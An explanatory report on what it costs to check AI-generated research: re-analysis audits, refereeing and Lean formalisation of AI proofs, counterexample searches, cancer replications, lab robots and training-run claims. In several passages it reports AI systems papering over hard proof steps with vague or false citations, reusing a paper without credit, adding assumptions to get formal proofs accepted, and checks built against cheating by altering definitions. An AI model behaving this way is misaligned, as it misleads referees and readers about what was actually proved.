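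In other cases, the verdict often depends on a debatable choice. A model from a second company repeated the whole procedure and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For paper H, it chose a different significance test, and the survival rate rose from 0% to 38%. For paper I, which is not in the table, it never proposed a control for pre-treatment trends, and the rate rose from 10% to 46%. A low survival rate can also mean that a study has too little data to detect a real effect in most variations. Gao and Xiao did not estimate a false-alarm rate, which would require running the system on papers already known to be sound.

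An expert therefore has to judge the choices that decide the result. If this takes three hours at $120 an hour, it adds $360 to a $56 audit. The $416 total is still much cheaper than a human multiverse analysis, but most of it pays for interpreting the output.

An auditor can also steer a re-analysis towards a preferred answer. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find a link between vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression and the other to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The researchers call the results conflicting, but only the conclusions conflict; the estimates are compatible. The first agent estimated that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D. Converted to the same scale, the second agent's estimate was close to zero,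 with a margin of error from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.06. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link.

### The audit of Saez and Zucman

In late October 2026, the economist and blogger Tyler Cowen publicised an AI audit of research by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026), an anonymous author had asked two agents, one based on Claude and the other on ChatGPT, to replicate the analysis in Saez and Zucman's papers. A third agent checked the results. The author published a summary alleging a number of problems but did not share the data or code behind the audit.

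Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job and compared Cowen to people who cast doubt on the harms of smoking. He pointed out that his and Saez's code and data are public and that other researchers have examined their work for years. None of this shows the papers are free of errors. Other papers have passed peer review with serious faults, and public data are useful partly because critics can re-analyse them.

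The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. saw the dispute as the start of a "replication revolution", because independent checks now take far less time and money. But he argued that replicators must accept the same scrutiny as the people they check, and that the missing code and data were reason enough to ignore this audit. Kelkar, a Berkeley colleague of the two economists, was more pessimistic. He thinks that cheap audits could help researchers who cooperate, but that opponents will use them to produce endless papers and replications.

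The Saez and Zucman audit used a third agent to check the other two, which was sensible but can't replace publishing the code. In Gao and Xiao's project, the reviewing agents found five faults in the system's own code that would have made results untrustworthy, and about 40 other major problems. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, which would have produced plausible numbers. Readers of the Saez and Zucman audit cannot tell whether it contains similar faults, or whether the third agent caught them.

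The answers used to test auditors also need checking. A review of the *HALLMARK* benchmark found that 27 papers labeled as invented were real. Litvak checked only a sample of his planted errors and of the AI judge's decisions, and in the study by Zubeldia's team, humans checked the detections for only one paper. More thorough checks would have taken more of the expert time that the audits were meant to save.

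The time needed to check an audit depends largely on what the auditor publishes. Suppose an audit alleges 20 errors and an expert charges $120 an hour. If the audit's code and data are available, the expert might need half an hour to trace each allegation, which comes to 10 hours, or $1,200. Without them, the expert has to reconstruct each analysis. At four hours per allegation, checking the audit would take 80 hours and cost $9,600.

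## Checking mathematical proofs by referee and by computer

A mathematical proof should contain all the evidence for its conclusion, so checking one takes expert time but no laboratory, new data or repeated experiment. In a trial in June 2026, AI systems wrote proofs for an average of $234 each, and experts then spent about a day and a half judging each one. A computer can do the logical part of this work once somebody has translated the proof into a formal language. The translation used to take weeks or years, but AI models can now do it for about $400 to $4,500 for the main theorems of a research paper.

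### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

The trial was the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved in at most eight pages but had not published. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves and gave each one 24 hours. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem. The other three, built by academic teams, were programs that call such models many times. One answer was lost to a technical fault, leaving 39.

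Thirty experts graded the anonymised proofs at a two-day meeting, with two or three experts per proof. They could rate a proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. If a proof contained an error, they were to choose minor revisions only if they were confident that the correction would not need review. The editors passed 17 of the 39 proofs as flawless or needing minor revisions, asked for major revisions to three, and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof.

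Generating the 39 proofs cost $9,116, or about $234 each. Thirty referees worked for two days, which is about 1.5 referee-days per proof. Assuming eight-hour days and a rate of $120 an hour, checking each proof took 12.3 hours of expert time worth about $1,480, roughly six times the cost of generating it. On this estimate, each referee's report took four to six hours. That is close to the time for an ordinary journal review, although the proofs were at most 12 pages long and each referee usually read several answers to the same problem.

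| System | Generation cost per proof | Proofs that passed | Cost per passing proof, with refereeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | $354 | 6 of 9 | $2,750 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | $480 | 5 of 10 | $3,910 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $12 | 5 of 10 | $2,980 |
| Momus (Princeton) | $101 | 1 of 10 | $15,780 |

ProofCouncil's proofs cost 30 times as much to generate as ChatGPT's, but more of them passed, so its cost per passing proof was slightly lower with refereeing included. With so few problems, that difference could easily be luck. Timeouts also corrupted part of Momus's run. It is much clearer that refereeing accounts for most of the cost, since ChatGPT's ten proofs cost $117 to generate and would cost about $14,770 to referee.

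Generating a proof used to take more work than checking one. Two mathematicians worked for four to five months on the research behind problem 6, which concerns lattices. ChatGPT solved the problem for $11 using the same general strategy, and all three referees found the proof correct.

### Why AI proofs take so long to referee

In many of the proofs, the AI systems worked through routine steps in detail but rushed the hardest ones. Sometimes they claimed that a crucial step followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that did not contain it. For problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. For problem 5, it cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with a negligible set of possible exceptions. Those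 exceptions were the main difficulty, and the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to spot the error.

This pattern makes refereeing slower because the amount of detail no longer shows where the difficulty lies. One proof, for example, explained why (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. A referee has to read through such passages to find the step that matters, look up the paper cited for it, and decide whether the gap can be filled. One proof for problem 8 relied on a supposed fact from the literature that turned out not to be there. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, which is closer to research than to checking. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair an answer to problem 10.

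An AI system can save referees some of this time by reporting when it has failed to solve a problem. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes proofs in ordinary language and has a separate component to check them. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, but more than 82% of its answers were correct. For 100 such exercises, experts would have at most 60 answers to read, about 11 of them wrong.

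### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant applies fixed rules to every step, so the result does not depend on a referee's judgement. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, the statement looks like this:

`∀ m n : ℤ, Even m → Even n → Even (m + n)`

TheMATH statement "the sum of two even numbers is even" means that for all integers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even. "Even" also needs a definition, for example that a number is even if it equals r + r for some integer r. The proof then sets m = a + a and n = b + b, and rearranges the sum as (a + b) + (a + b). A human reader accepts the rearrangement at a glance, but the proof assistant Lean needs the rules of addition that justify it. Once the proof is complete, a small program called the kernel checks each step. This takes computer time but no expertise, and is usually very little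 work compared with writing the formal proof.

Translators can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts provisionally, or assume a statement as an axiom. A checker must therefore confirm that the finished proof contains no placeholders or unexpected axioms. Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, also guards against deliberate cheating. It confirms that the submission proves exactly the required statement and has not changed any definition the statement uses (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). It then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the protected environment in which it runs.

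When a translation fails, the original proof may still be right. The translator may have run out of money, or the proof may rely on a theorem missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of proved mathematics. A failed translation is therefore weak evidence of an error, like an agent's failure to re-run a machine-learning paper. If the formal proof is completed, however, it is very strong evidence that its statement is true.

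### What translation costs

Formalising a research paper by hand can take weeks of work by someone fluent in both the subject and Lean, according to *PaperFormalizer* (2026). At $120 an hour, four 40-hour weeks would cost $19,200. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for economics and computation, reports that language models became good enough to do non-trivial work of this kind in early 2026.

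*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for seven papers. Its system, Theo, first translates the definitions and tests each one by trying to prove simple facts about it. It then translates the main theorems and breaks their proofs into smaller lemmas. When a paper relies on a result from earlier work, Theo can assume that result as an axiom.

| Subject of the main theorems | Model usage at list prices | Statements assumed |
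|---|---|---|
| Covering the edges of a graph with cycles (OpenAI) | $438 | 3 |
| Fractional and integral covers | $688 | 1 |
| Choosing a location by taking medians | $1,240 | 0 |
| Communication costs of solving several problems together | $1,697 | 0 |
| Points in the plane at unit distance (OpenAI) | $2,481 | 2 |
| Reconstructing a sequence from damaged copies | $2,609 | 2 |
| Identifying a mixture of two bell curves | $4,527 | 3 |

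The median price of a formal check is about $1,700, slightly more than the estimated $1,480 for refereeing a First Proof solution. But the formal check is much more reliable on logic, and its price should fall as models get cheaper. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues actually paid about $1,200 for all seven papers, or $171 each, because they used flat-rate subscriptions. Neither price includes the labour of the people who guided the system and compared the formal statements with the papers.

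The effort of checking a proof by computer also depends on how much the translator assumes. The unit-distance paper disproves a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's original proof is 18 pages long. One formal version is 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it has to derive a deep earlier result from first principles, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Theo's version assumes two earlier results and takes 14,831 lines. It checks less, but referees don't usually re-prove cited theorems either.

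The largest translation so far is of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant to formalise the proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents completed the formalisation in 11 days, using only Lean's standard axioms. Anthropic reports that they generated 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion output tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Sonnet 5, the output alone would cost about $60,000, though the actual cost was probably higher because the agents used a stronger model.

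### Finding and checking new proofs on a budget

The cost of a proof in the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős covers both generation and verification, because an AI system gets credit only for a proof it writes in Lean. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures that he considered important and difficult. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

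GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the other models solved none. Astra's full run cost roughly $20,000, so each solution cost about $10,000 including failures. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, but total spending exceeded $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five.

No referee had to check these attempts. If all 340 attempts in the main test had produced prose proofs that each took 1.5 referee-days to grade, the grading would have taken 510 referee-days. But requiring Lean may have caused some failures, because a model could find a correct argument and reach its spending limit while translating it.

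OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, announced solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten groups of open problems. An internal version of Astra found the arguments. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the 249-page manuscript came with formal proofs that contain no "sorry", the placeholder Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

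OpenAI's announcement puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. But Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post named after the announcement, understood the figure as less than $2,000 per problem. OpenAI based its figure on the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra. Adamczewski and Bloom put Astra's prices at about twice as high, which would roughly double either figure.

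The price covers only the search for solutions, not the manuscripts or the Lean translation. As Willison points out, OpenAI did not disclose how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve. In the main run of FrontierMath Erdős, about 98% of the spending went to such failures.

Even so, refereeing the manuscript would probably cost far more than finding the arguments did. First Proof's referees spent at least an hour of combined time per page. At that rate, 249 pages would take about 250 hours, or $30,000. The Lean proofs can replace much of that work, but only the checking of logical correctness.

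### Searching for counterexamples

A theorem can sometimes be shown to be false without translating its proof into a form a computer can check. If a theorem claims that every object of some kind has a property, one object without the property refutes it, and checking that object is often much easier than following the proof. *From Euler to Today* (2025) describes an early AI search for such counterexamples, which reported errors in mathematical papers from several periods, including work by Euler and Dirichlet.

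MathArena, a project that evaluates AI models on mathematics, ran a larger search in October 2026. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, describes it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from arXiv papers and looked for explicit counterexamples to them. A further step verified each counterexample and classified its severity.

| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
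|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| The wording fails in an edge case, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A major error in a central claim | 6.0% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger thinks authors probably caused much of the fall by running an AI check and correcting their papers before posting them. Colleagues have told him they do this. He also suggests that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that errors in an AI-written argument may be harder for a model to detect. If authors are correcting their papers, the newer ones are more reliable, but if the model is missing more errors, they may be no better than before.

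The 1.5% is only two papers. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 137 would have had major errors, and chance alone would produce two or fewer only about one time in a hundred. So the fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Planting errors in AI-written and human-written papers and comparing how many the model catches would test the second explanation directly.

A counterexample search can also miss an invalid proof of a true theorem. While Soltani Moakhar and colleagues were translating the paper on fractional and integral covers, their system found that one of its lemmas was false, and experts confirmed the gap. The paper had already appeared at the STOC conference. Its main theorem may still be true, and if it is, no search will find a counterexample to it.

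### Does the formal statement mean what the author meant?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the intended one. Suppose someone translating Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean forgot to require positive integers. The statement would be false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and trying to prove it would expose the mistake. If the translation instead covered only exponents divisible by four, a case Fermat could prove, Lean would accept a proof of a much weaker theorem.

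Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, measured how often such mistakes occur. Their system translated 20 papers on mathematical optimisation, using an average of about 111 million tokens per paper, and Lean accepted every project without placeholders. Four experts then compared the statements with the papers and judged 21 of 494 to be unfaithful, spread over seven papers. (The paper-by-paper figures add up to slightly more, 24 of 497.)

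Some unfaithful statements assumed facts that the proof should have derived. The system's design allows this, because it may add an assumption when repeated proof attempts have failed and the planning agent judges the assumption to be missing. An AI-written prose proof can hide a difficult step behind a vague citation, while a formal proof can turn the same difficulty into an extra condition in the theorem. The extra condition is easier to find, because a reader can compare the formal theorem with the original statement without reading the proof.

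The papers had about 25 statements each. If two experts each needed ten minutes per statement (a guess), checking one paper would take a little over eight hours in total and cost $1,000. Someone who only wants to rely on the main theorem can check only its statement, the definitions it uses and any results it assumes. Lean verifies the steps in between, even if some of the lemmas differ from those in the paper.

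Sometimes only the author can settle what a paper means. When the developers of *PaperFormalizer* translated one of their own papers, on the effects of treatments under extreme conditions, the system had to spell out 94 interpretations, and the authors had to answer four further questions. Five of the paper's seven results were wrong as printed. For one of them, the system constructed an example where the paper's formula gives 3/2 but the correct value is 3/4. The authors added the missing conditions and repaired the results, and Lean then accepted proofs of all seven. An outside checker could have found the errors, but might have repaired them in ways that lost the part of a result the authors cared about most.

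Even a short, famous problem can be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent resolved nine formal statements drawn from seven Erdős problems. The agent unambiguously resolved four of the seven problems. A fifth asked about the "density" of a set, which has several definitions. The agent proved the claim under one definition and disproved it under another, and the question remains open under a third. The other two problems remain open because the agent resolved only some of the parts or a variant.

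### Novelty, credit and understanding

A correct proof of the intended statement may still be unimportant or already known. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and checked the answers with AI grading and human experts. Aletheia solved four open questions by itself, but most of the solutions were quite elementary. The researchers rated the novelty of their results as negligible for problems 652, 654 and 1040 and minor for problem 1051, although a generalisation of 1051 led to a research paper. They excluded another solved problem because it was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's school olympiad team. They note that only a few experts can judge the novelty and significance of most research results.

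Experts also have to trace where the ideas came from. First Proof's referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 24 of the 39 proofs, including nine of ChatGPT's ten. Several answers to problem 2 followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz so closely that they reused its labels, in some cases without citing it. The editors still passed three of them, because the rules did not allow referees to mark a correct proof below "minor revisions" for bad citations. Lean would also accept such a proof, since it doesn't check attribution.

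OpenAI's ten results led to a public dispute about credit. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, accused the company of effectively plagiarising his work in its result on packing spheres in high dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The key step of another result, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit those ideas properly in the manuscript. He blamed the publicity, including its original claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

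OpenAI corrected that claim and promised small updates to the manuscript. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. Melanie Matchett Wood had raised a similar concern about OpenAI's earlier unit-distance proof, saying in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that very similar ideas in the literature had gone uncredited. None of these objections concerns the correctness of the proofs, so a formal check could not have prevented the dispute.

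Mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere. The formal checks established that GPT-6 Astra's five solutions in FrontierMath Erdős are correct, but experts have only begun to work out what ideas they contain. Astra disproved problem 74 in six separate attempts, which appear, at first look, to contain three distinct arguments. Bloom found the disproof of problem 1, a question Erdős posed in 1931, more natural to understand in terms of lattices (regular grids of points). He has written informal explanations of all five solutions, but regards them as placeholders until human experts write full papers.

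## Checks that need new data, laboratory work or large training runs

Some claims go beyond the data their authors collected, so a checker has to gather new evidence. In cancer biology, repeating selected experiments from one paper cost about $52,600 on average, and the whole process took nearly four years. Better software may be unable to reduce the physical time and materials such checks need, the number of people or samples, the computing for a very large training run, or the judgment of what is worth testing, though part of each is avoidable.

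Fa and Culjak explain that a checker may need new evidence because an agent that keeps changing the statistical analysis of a fixed dataset mostly adds explanations that fit the same data. Ruling one out takes an experiment that would come out differently if the explanation were wrong. An agent that writes software, by contrast, can run each version of a program and discard the ones that fail.

Sometimes another group has already collected suitable data. Fa and Culjak describe POPPER, a system that tests hypotheses against existing databases. It performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. In the invented X-ray study, old images from a second hospital could reveal that a program recognises the first hospital's scanner. Such a test costs far less than a new study, so it makes sense to look for existing data first.

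### Repeating cancer experiments

Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat key experiments from high-impact papers published from 2010 to 2012. For each paper, the team wrote a detailed plan and had a journal review it before the laboratory work began. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports how many experiments completed each stage.

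| Stage | Experiments | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 193 | 53 |
| Kept after contact with the original authors | 110 | Not reported |
| Submitted for review | 97 | 32 |
| Accepted | 87 | 29 |
| Started | 76 | Not reported |
| Completed | 50 | 23 |

None of the 193 experiments had a published description complete enough for the team to repeat it without asking the authors. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but gave no help or did not reply for 32%. The team could not get any of the original data for 68% of the experiments, and sometimes had to estimate results from the height of bars in a graph.

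Obtaining materials caused further delays. One group agreed to share a plasmid, a ring of DNA that researchers use to put genes into cells. More than a year later the legal agreement was still unfinished, so the team remade the plasmid at its own expense.

Even though their plans had been approved, 51 of the 76 experiments that started needed changes, and the team made all the changes in only 21 of those 51. In one study, tumour cells that should have glowed inside mice gave no detectable light, so the team had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study before it could test the drug. In a study of brain tumours, too few cells switched on a required gene, and the team gave up after several attempts without testing the original claim.

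*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* puts the project's cost at about $53,000 per experiment in the main text, but its appendix gives $52,574 per replication study and a total of $1,524,640. Dividing that total by the 29 papers with accepted plans gives $52,574, so the figure is per paper. Fifty experiments at $53,000 each would have cost $2.65 million. The cost per completed experiment was about $30,500, including the money spent on experiments that the team never finished.

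These figures exclude donated materials, discounts from laboratories and the cost of the staff who managed the project. The original budget was $25,000 per paper. Grens reports in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* that the project reduced its target from 50 papers to 37 as the cost per paper approached $40,000. If an AI system wrote a cancer paper from existing data for $140, a check at $52,574 would cost about 375 times as much.

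The process took 197 weeks on average.

| Phase | Average weeks |
|---|---|
| Designing the replication | 30 |
| Peer review of the plan | 19 |
| Preparing the experiments | 12 |
| Laboratory work | 90 |
| Analysis and writing | 24 |
| Peer review of the results | 22 |

Laboratory work took 90 weeks, less than half of the total time. If AI reduced the design and analysis phases to a week each, the total would fall to 145 weeks. Better documentation might also have saved some of the laboratory time by preventing failed attempts, but tumours would still need time to grow in mice.

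This spending did not always show whether the original result was correct. Work on four of the 29 papers stopped without any experimental outcome, according to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) analysed the completed experiments. They could assess 112 effects against five criteria, and 46% of those effects replicated by a majority of the criteria. The others may have been false, or may have depended on a condition that neither the original team nor the replication team recognised.

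### Can automated laboratories lower the cost?

Robots can make simple tests much cheaper. In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) used software to search breast cancer papers and extract about 36,000 statements that a drug changes a gene's activity. They tested 74 of these statements in about 18 months with a laboratory robot named Eve. They estimate that testing all 36,000 with more automation would take five years and cost $10 million, or $278 per statement.

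That estimate is less than 1% of the cost per paper in the cancer project, but the test is much narrower. Eve used one standard method and two types of breast cancer cell, regardless of what the original experiments had used. Roper and colleagues found a significant change for 43 statements and counted 22 as confirmed, only six of them in the same type of cell as the original paper. In about a dozen other cases, the gene's activity changed in the opposite direction from the published result. The paper could be wrong in those cases, or the effect could differ between cells. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the original experiment more closely, which would cost more.

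In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* announced a much larger automated project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested them. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one reduced the cost of the protein from $698 to $422 per gram.

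Automation changed which costs mattered. Smith and colleagues write that automated laboratories spend most of their money on reagents and consumables, and less on staff. Automation also produced more results per day, although it did not speed up the reactions. The mixtures generally still had to incubate for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, but a plate held 78 different mixtures and the laboratory could incubate many plates together.

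In this search for a better mixture, Ginkgo's staff wrote the robot instructions and could reuse them for thousands of mixtures. Replication is harder to automate because every paper may need a different procedure. Suppose, with invented figures, that setting up a procedure costs $10,000 and each test costs $5. Spread over 36,000 tests, set-up adds 28 cents per test. In a replication with 20 tests, it adds $500 per test.

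Setting up automated experiments is still slow. PNNL (2026), an American national laboratory, reports that a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks preparing one experiment for a robot. It has built an AI agent, AutoLabs, to translate a scientist's goals into robot instructions. In chemistry, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) notes that connecting instruments, procedures and data takes substantial engineering even once the written protocol is automated. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, are less suitable for work that needs improvisation, custom equipment or hands-on expertise.

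Laboratory machines are getting cheaper. *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) describes a liquid-handling robot made from a 3D printer for $1,400. Using a refurbished pipette and a discounted printer lowers the cost to about $1,000, less than a tenth of the price of a comparable commercial model. This helps with experiments that consist mainly of moving liquids, but it doesn't reduce the price of mice or the time they take to develop tumours. None of these figures is the cost of replicating a whole paper, so the saving on a typical replication is unknown.

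A robot's result can also need checking. One mixture in the Ginkgo project produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but 0.29 in a 384-well plate, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture in the plate. Someone who checked the result in plates to save money would have found less than a tenth of the reported yield, even though the report was accurate. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny focused on whether it had identified those compounds correctly.

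### How many people a test needs

Suppose a checker gives a treatment to one group of n people and a placebo to another group of the same size. Let d be the true difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. The estimated difference has a standard error of √(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference must be about 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

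n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people. The table assumes an invented cost of $200 per person.

| Effect (d) | People in each group | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | $6,400 |
| 0.5 | 64 | $25,600 |
| 0.2 | 400 | $160,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | $640,000 |

Software can make recruitment and analysis cheaper, but it can't lower these numbers, because they come from the natural variation between people.

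A replication often has to detect a smaller effect than the original paper reported. In the cancer project, the median effect for positive results was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original experiments. Detecting an effect 85% smaller takes about 44 times as many people or animals. If a paper reports an effect of 0.5 standard deviations and that figure is accurate, a replication with 64 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect is only 0.075, the chance is about 7%, and a reliable test would need more than 2,800 people per group.

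The smaller study, with 64 people per group, can still be useful. Its margin of error is about 0.35, so a result of 0.075 would give a range from about −0.27 to 0.42. That range excludes the published 0.5 but includes zero. Showing that a published effect is exaggerated can therefore cost much less than finding out whether any effect exists.

A better design can reduce the number of people a study needs by reducing variation. The checker can give each person both the treatment and the placebo, then compare the two results. For an effect of 0.2, this reduces the total from 800 people to about 200 if the two results have a correlation of 0.5. This design doesn't work for treatments with lasting effects, such as a vaccine. Another option is to measure everyone before treatment and adjust for the differences, which cuts the number of people needed by about half if the earlier and later measurements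 have a correlation of 0.7.

More precise equipment has the same effect. In early rounds of the Ginkgo project, repeated tests of the same mixture could vary by more than 40% of their average. GPT-5 criticised this variation in its notes, and staff changed several chemical solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately. The typical variation fell to 17%. With that reduction, a laboratory would need between a sixth and a fifth as many repeats for the same precision. So AI can indirectly lower the cost of a sample by helping to make the experiment less variable.

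### Claims about very large training runs

Only a comparable run can directly test a claim about a very large training run. Suppose a company claims that its new method trains a better language model than the standard method when each uses 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one run takes about 7 million GPU-hours. At *Athanor*'s price of $3.49 per GPU-hour, one run costs about $24 million, and running both methods costs about $48 million.

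As with smaller experiments, repeating a large training run need not cost more than the original, but few outside checkers can afford it. Cheaper chips would lower the cost, while an agent that handles the set-up would save very little. A checker could also save money by using a more efficient training method, but would then be testing a different claim.

Smaller runs can test whether the advantage changes with scale. The gains in this table are invented.

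| Operations per run | Cost of one run with each method | Gain in accuracy from the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | $4,800 | 4 points |
| 10²² | $48,000 | 3 points |
| 10²³ | $485,000 | 2 points |
| 10²⁵ | $48 million | Not tested |

The three smaller comparisons cost about 1% as much as the large one. The gain shrinks by a point with each tenfold increase in computing, so if the trend continued, it would disappear at 10²⁵. This is a good reason to doubt the company's claim but does not refute it, because the trend could level off. Some abilities and faults may also appear only in large models.

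Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a gain could be luck. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gain of 1.5 points is an effect of d = 1, and by the rule above, each method needs 16 runs. All 32 runs would cost about $78,000 at 10²¹ operations per run and about $776 million at 10²⁵. In practice, a checker would measure the variation in small runs and assume that large runs vary about as much.

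Authors can help by publishing the seeds and execution records needed to reproduce a run, but many do not. Ding and colleagues found that, of 24 systems that automate research, 83% had public code but only 38% had public seeds or execution records.

A checker can re-run part of the training from saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at different points in training. The checker starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next 1% of the training for about $240,000, and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. If the company had misreported a tenth of the run, checking ten such segments at random would find at least one bad segment about 65% of the time, for a tenth of the price of the run. This assumes that the checker can tell a bad segment from small numerical differences between computers. Cryptographic records of the computation might make such checks cheaper.

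Checkpoints can also show when an ability appeared or what a late change in the training data did. But they come from a run that used the new method, so somebody has to train a second model to find out how well the standard method would have done with the same amount of computing.

### Deciding what is worth testing

Replication can cost more than $50,000 per paper, so nobody will replicate everything, and someone has to choose which papers to check. Errington and colleagues argue that only a small part of the literature strongly influences later research, and that a modest amount of replication could do a lot of good if it focused on that part. A checker also has to decide whether an experiment tests the claim that matters. These judgments take much less time than the laboratory work, but a poor one can waste all of that work.

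In *The second half of harness design*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect people to keep deciding which kinds of question deserve effort and how much money to spend on them. One argument for this is that importance depends on what people value, so no experiment can establish whether a rare childhood cancer deserves more money than a common skin complaint. Experience may matter too. Ding and colleagues cite criticism that current agents choose problems in a biased way and lack the practical knowledge scientists pick up in a laboratory.

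The opposing argument is that much scientific judgment is prediction. A reviewer who calls a result important may be predicting that others will build on it, and one who questions a choice of cells may be predicting that the result will not hold in other cells. Time or further experiments can show whether such predictions were right, so an AI system could learn to make them. The feedback may take years, but human experts face the same delay.

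Human judgment is also less stable than this division of labour suggests. When the cancer project planned a replication on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, reviewers accepted some different cell lines. After the results failed to match the original, reviewers said the different cells were a likely explanation, which may be right, and wanted the team to call the replication inconclusive.

In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 suggested several useful ingredients before it had seen a paper in which other researchers found the same ones important. A second AI model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the proposed experiments, but the best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the scoring helped.

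People had also chosen the goal of making one fluorescent test protein as cheaply as possible. When the team used one of the improved mixtures to make twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six, although a more sensitive test detected nine. An AI system could have predicted some of those failures and proposed a broader goal. Whether the broader goal would have been worth the extra money depends on who needs the proteins and how much they would pay.

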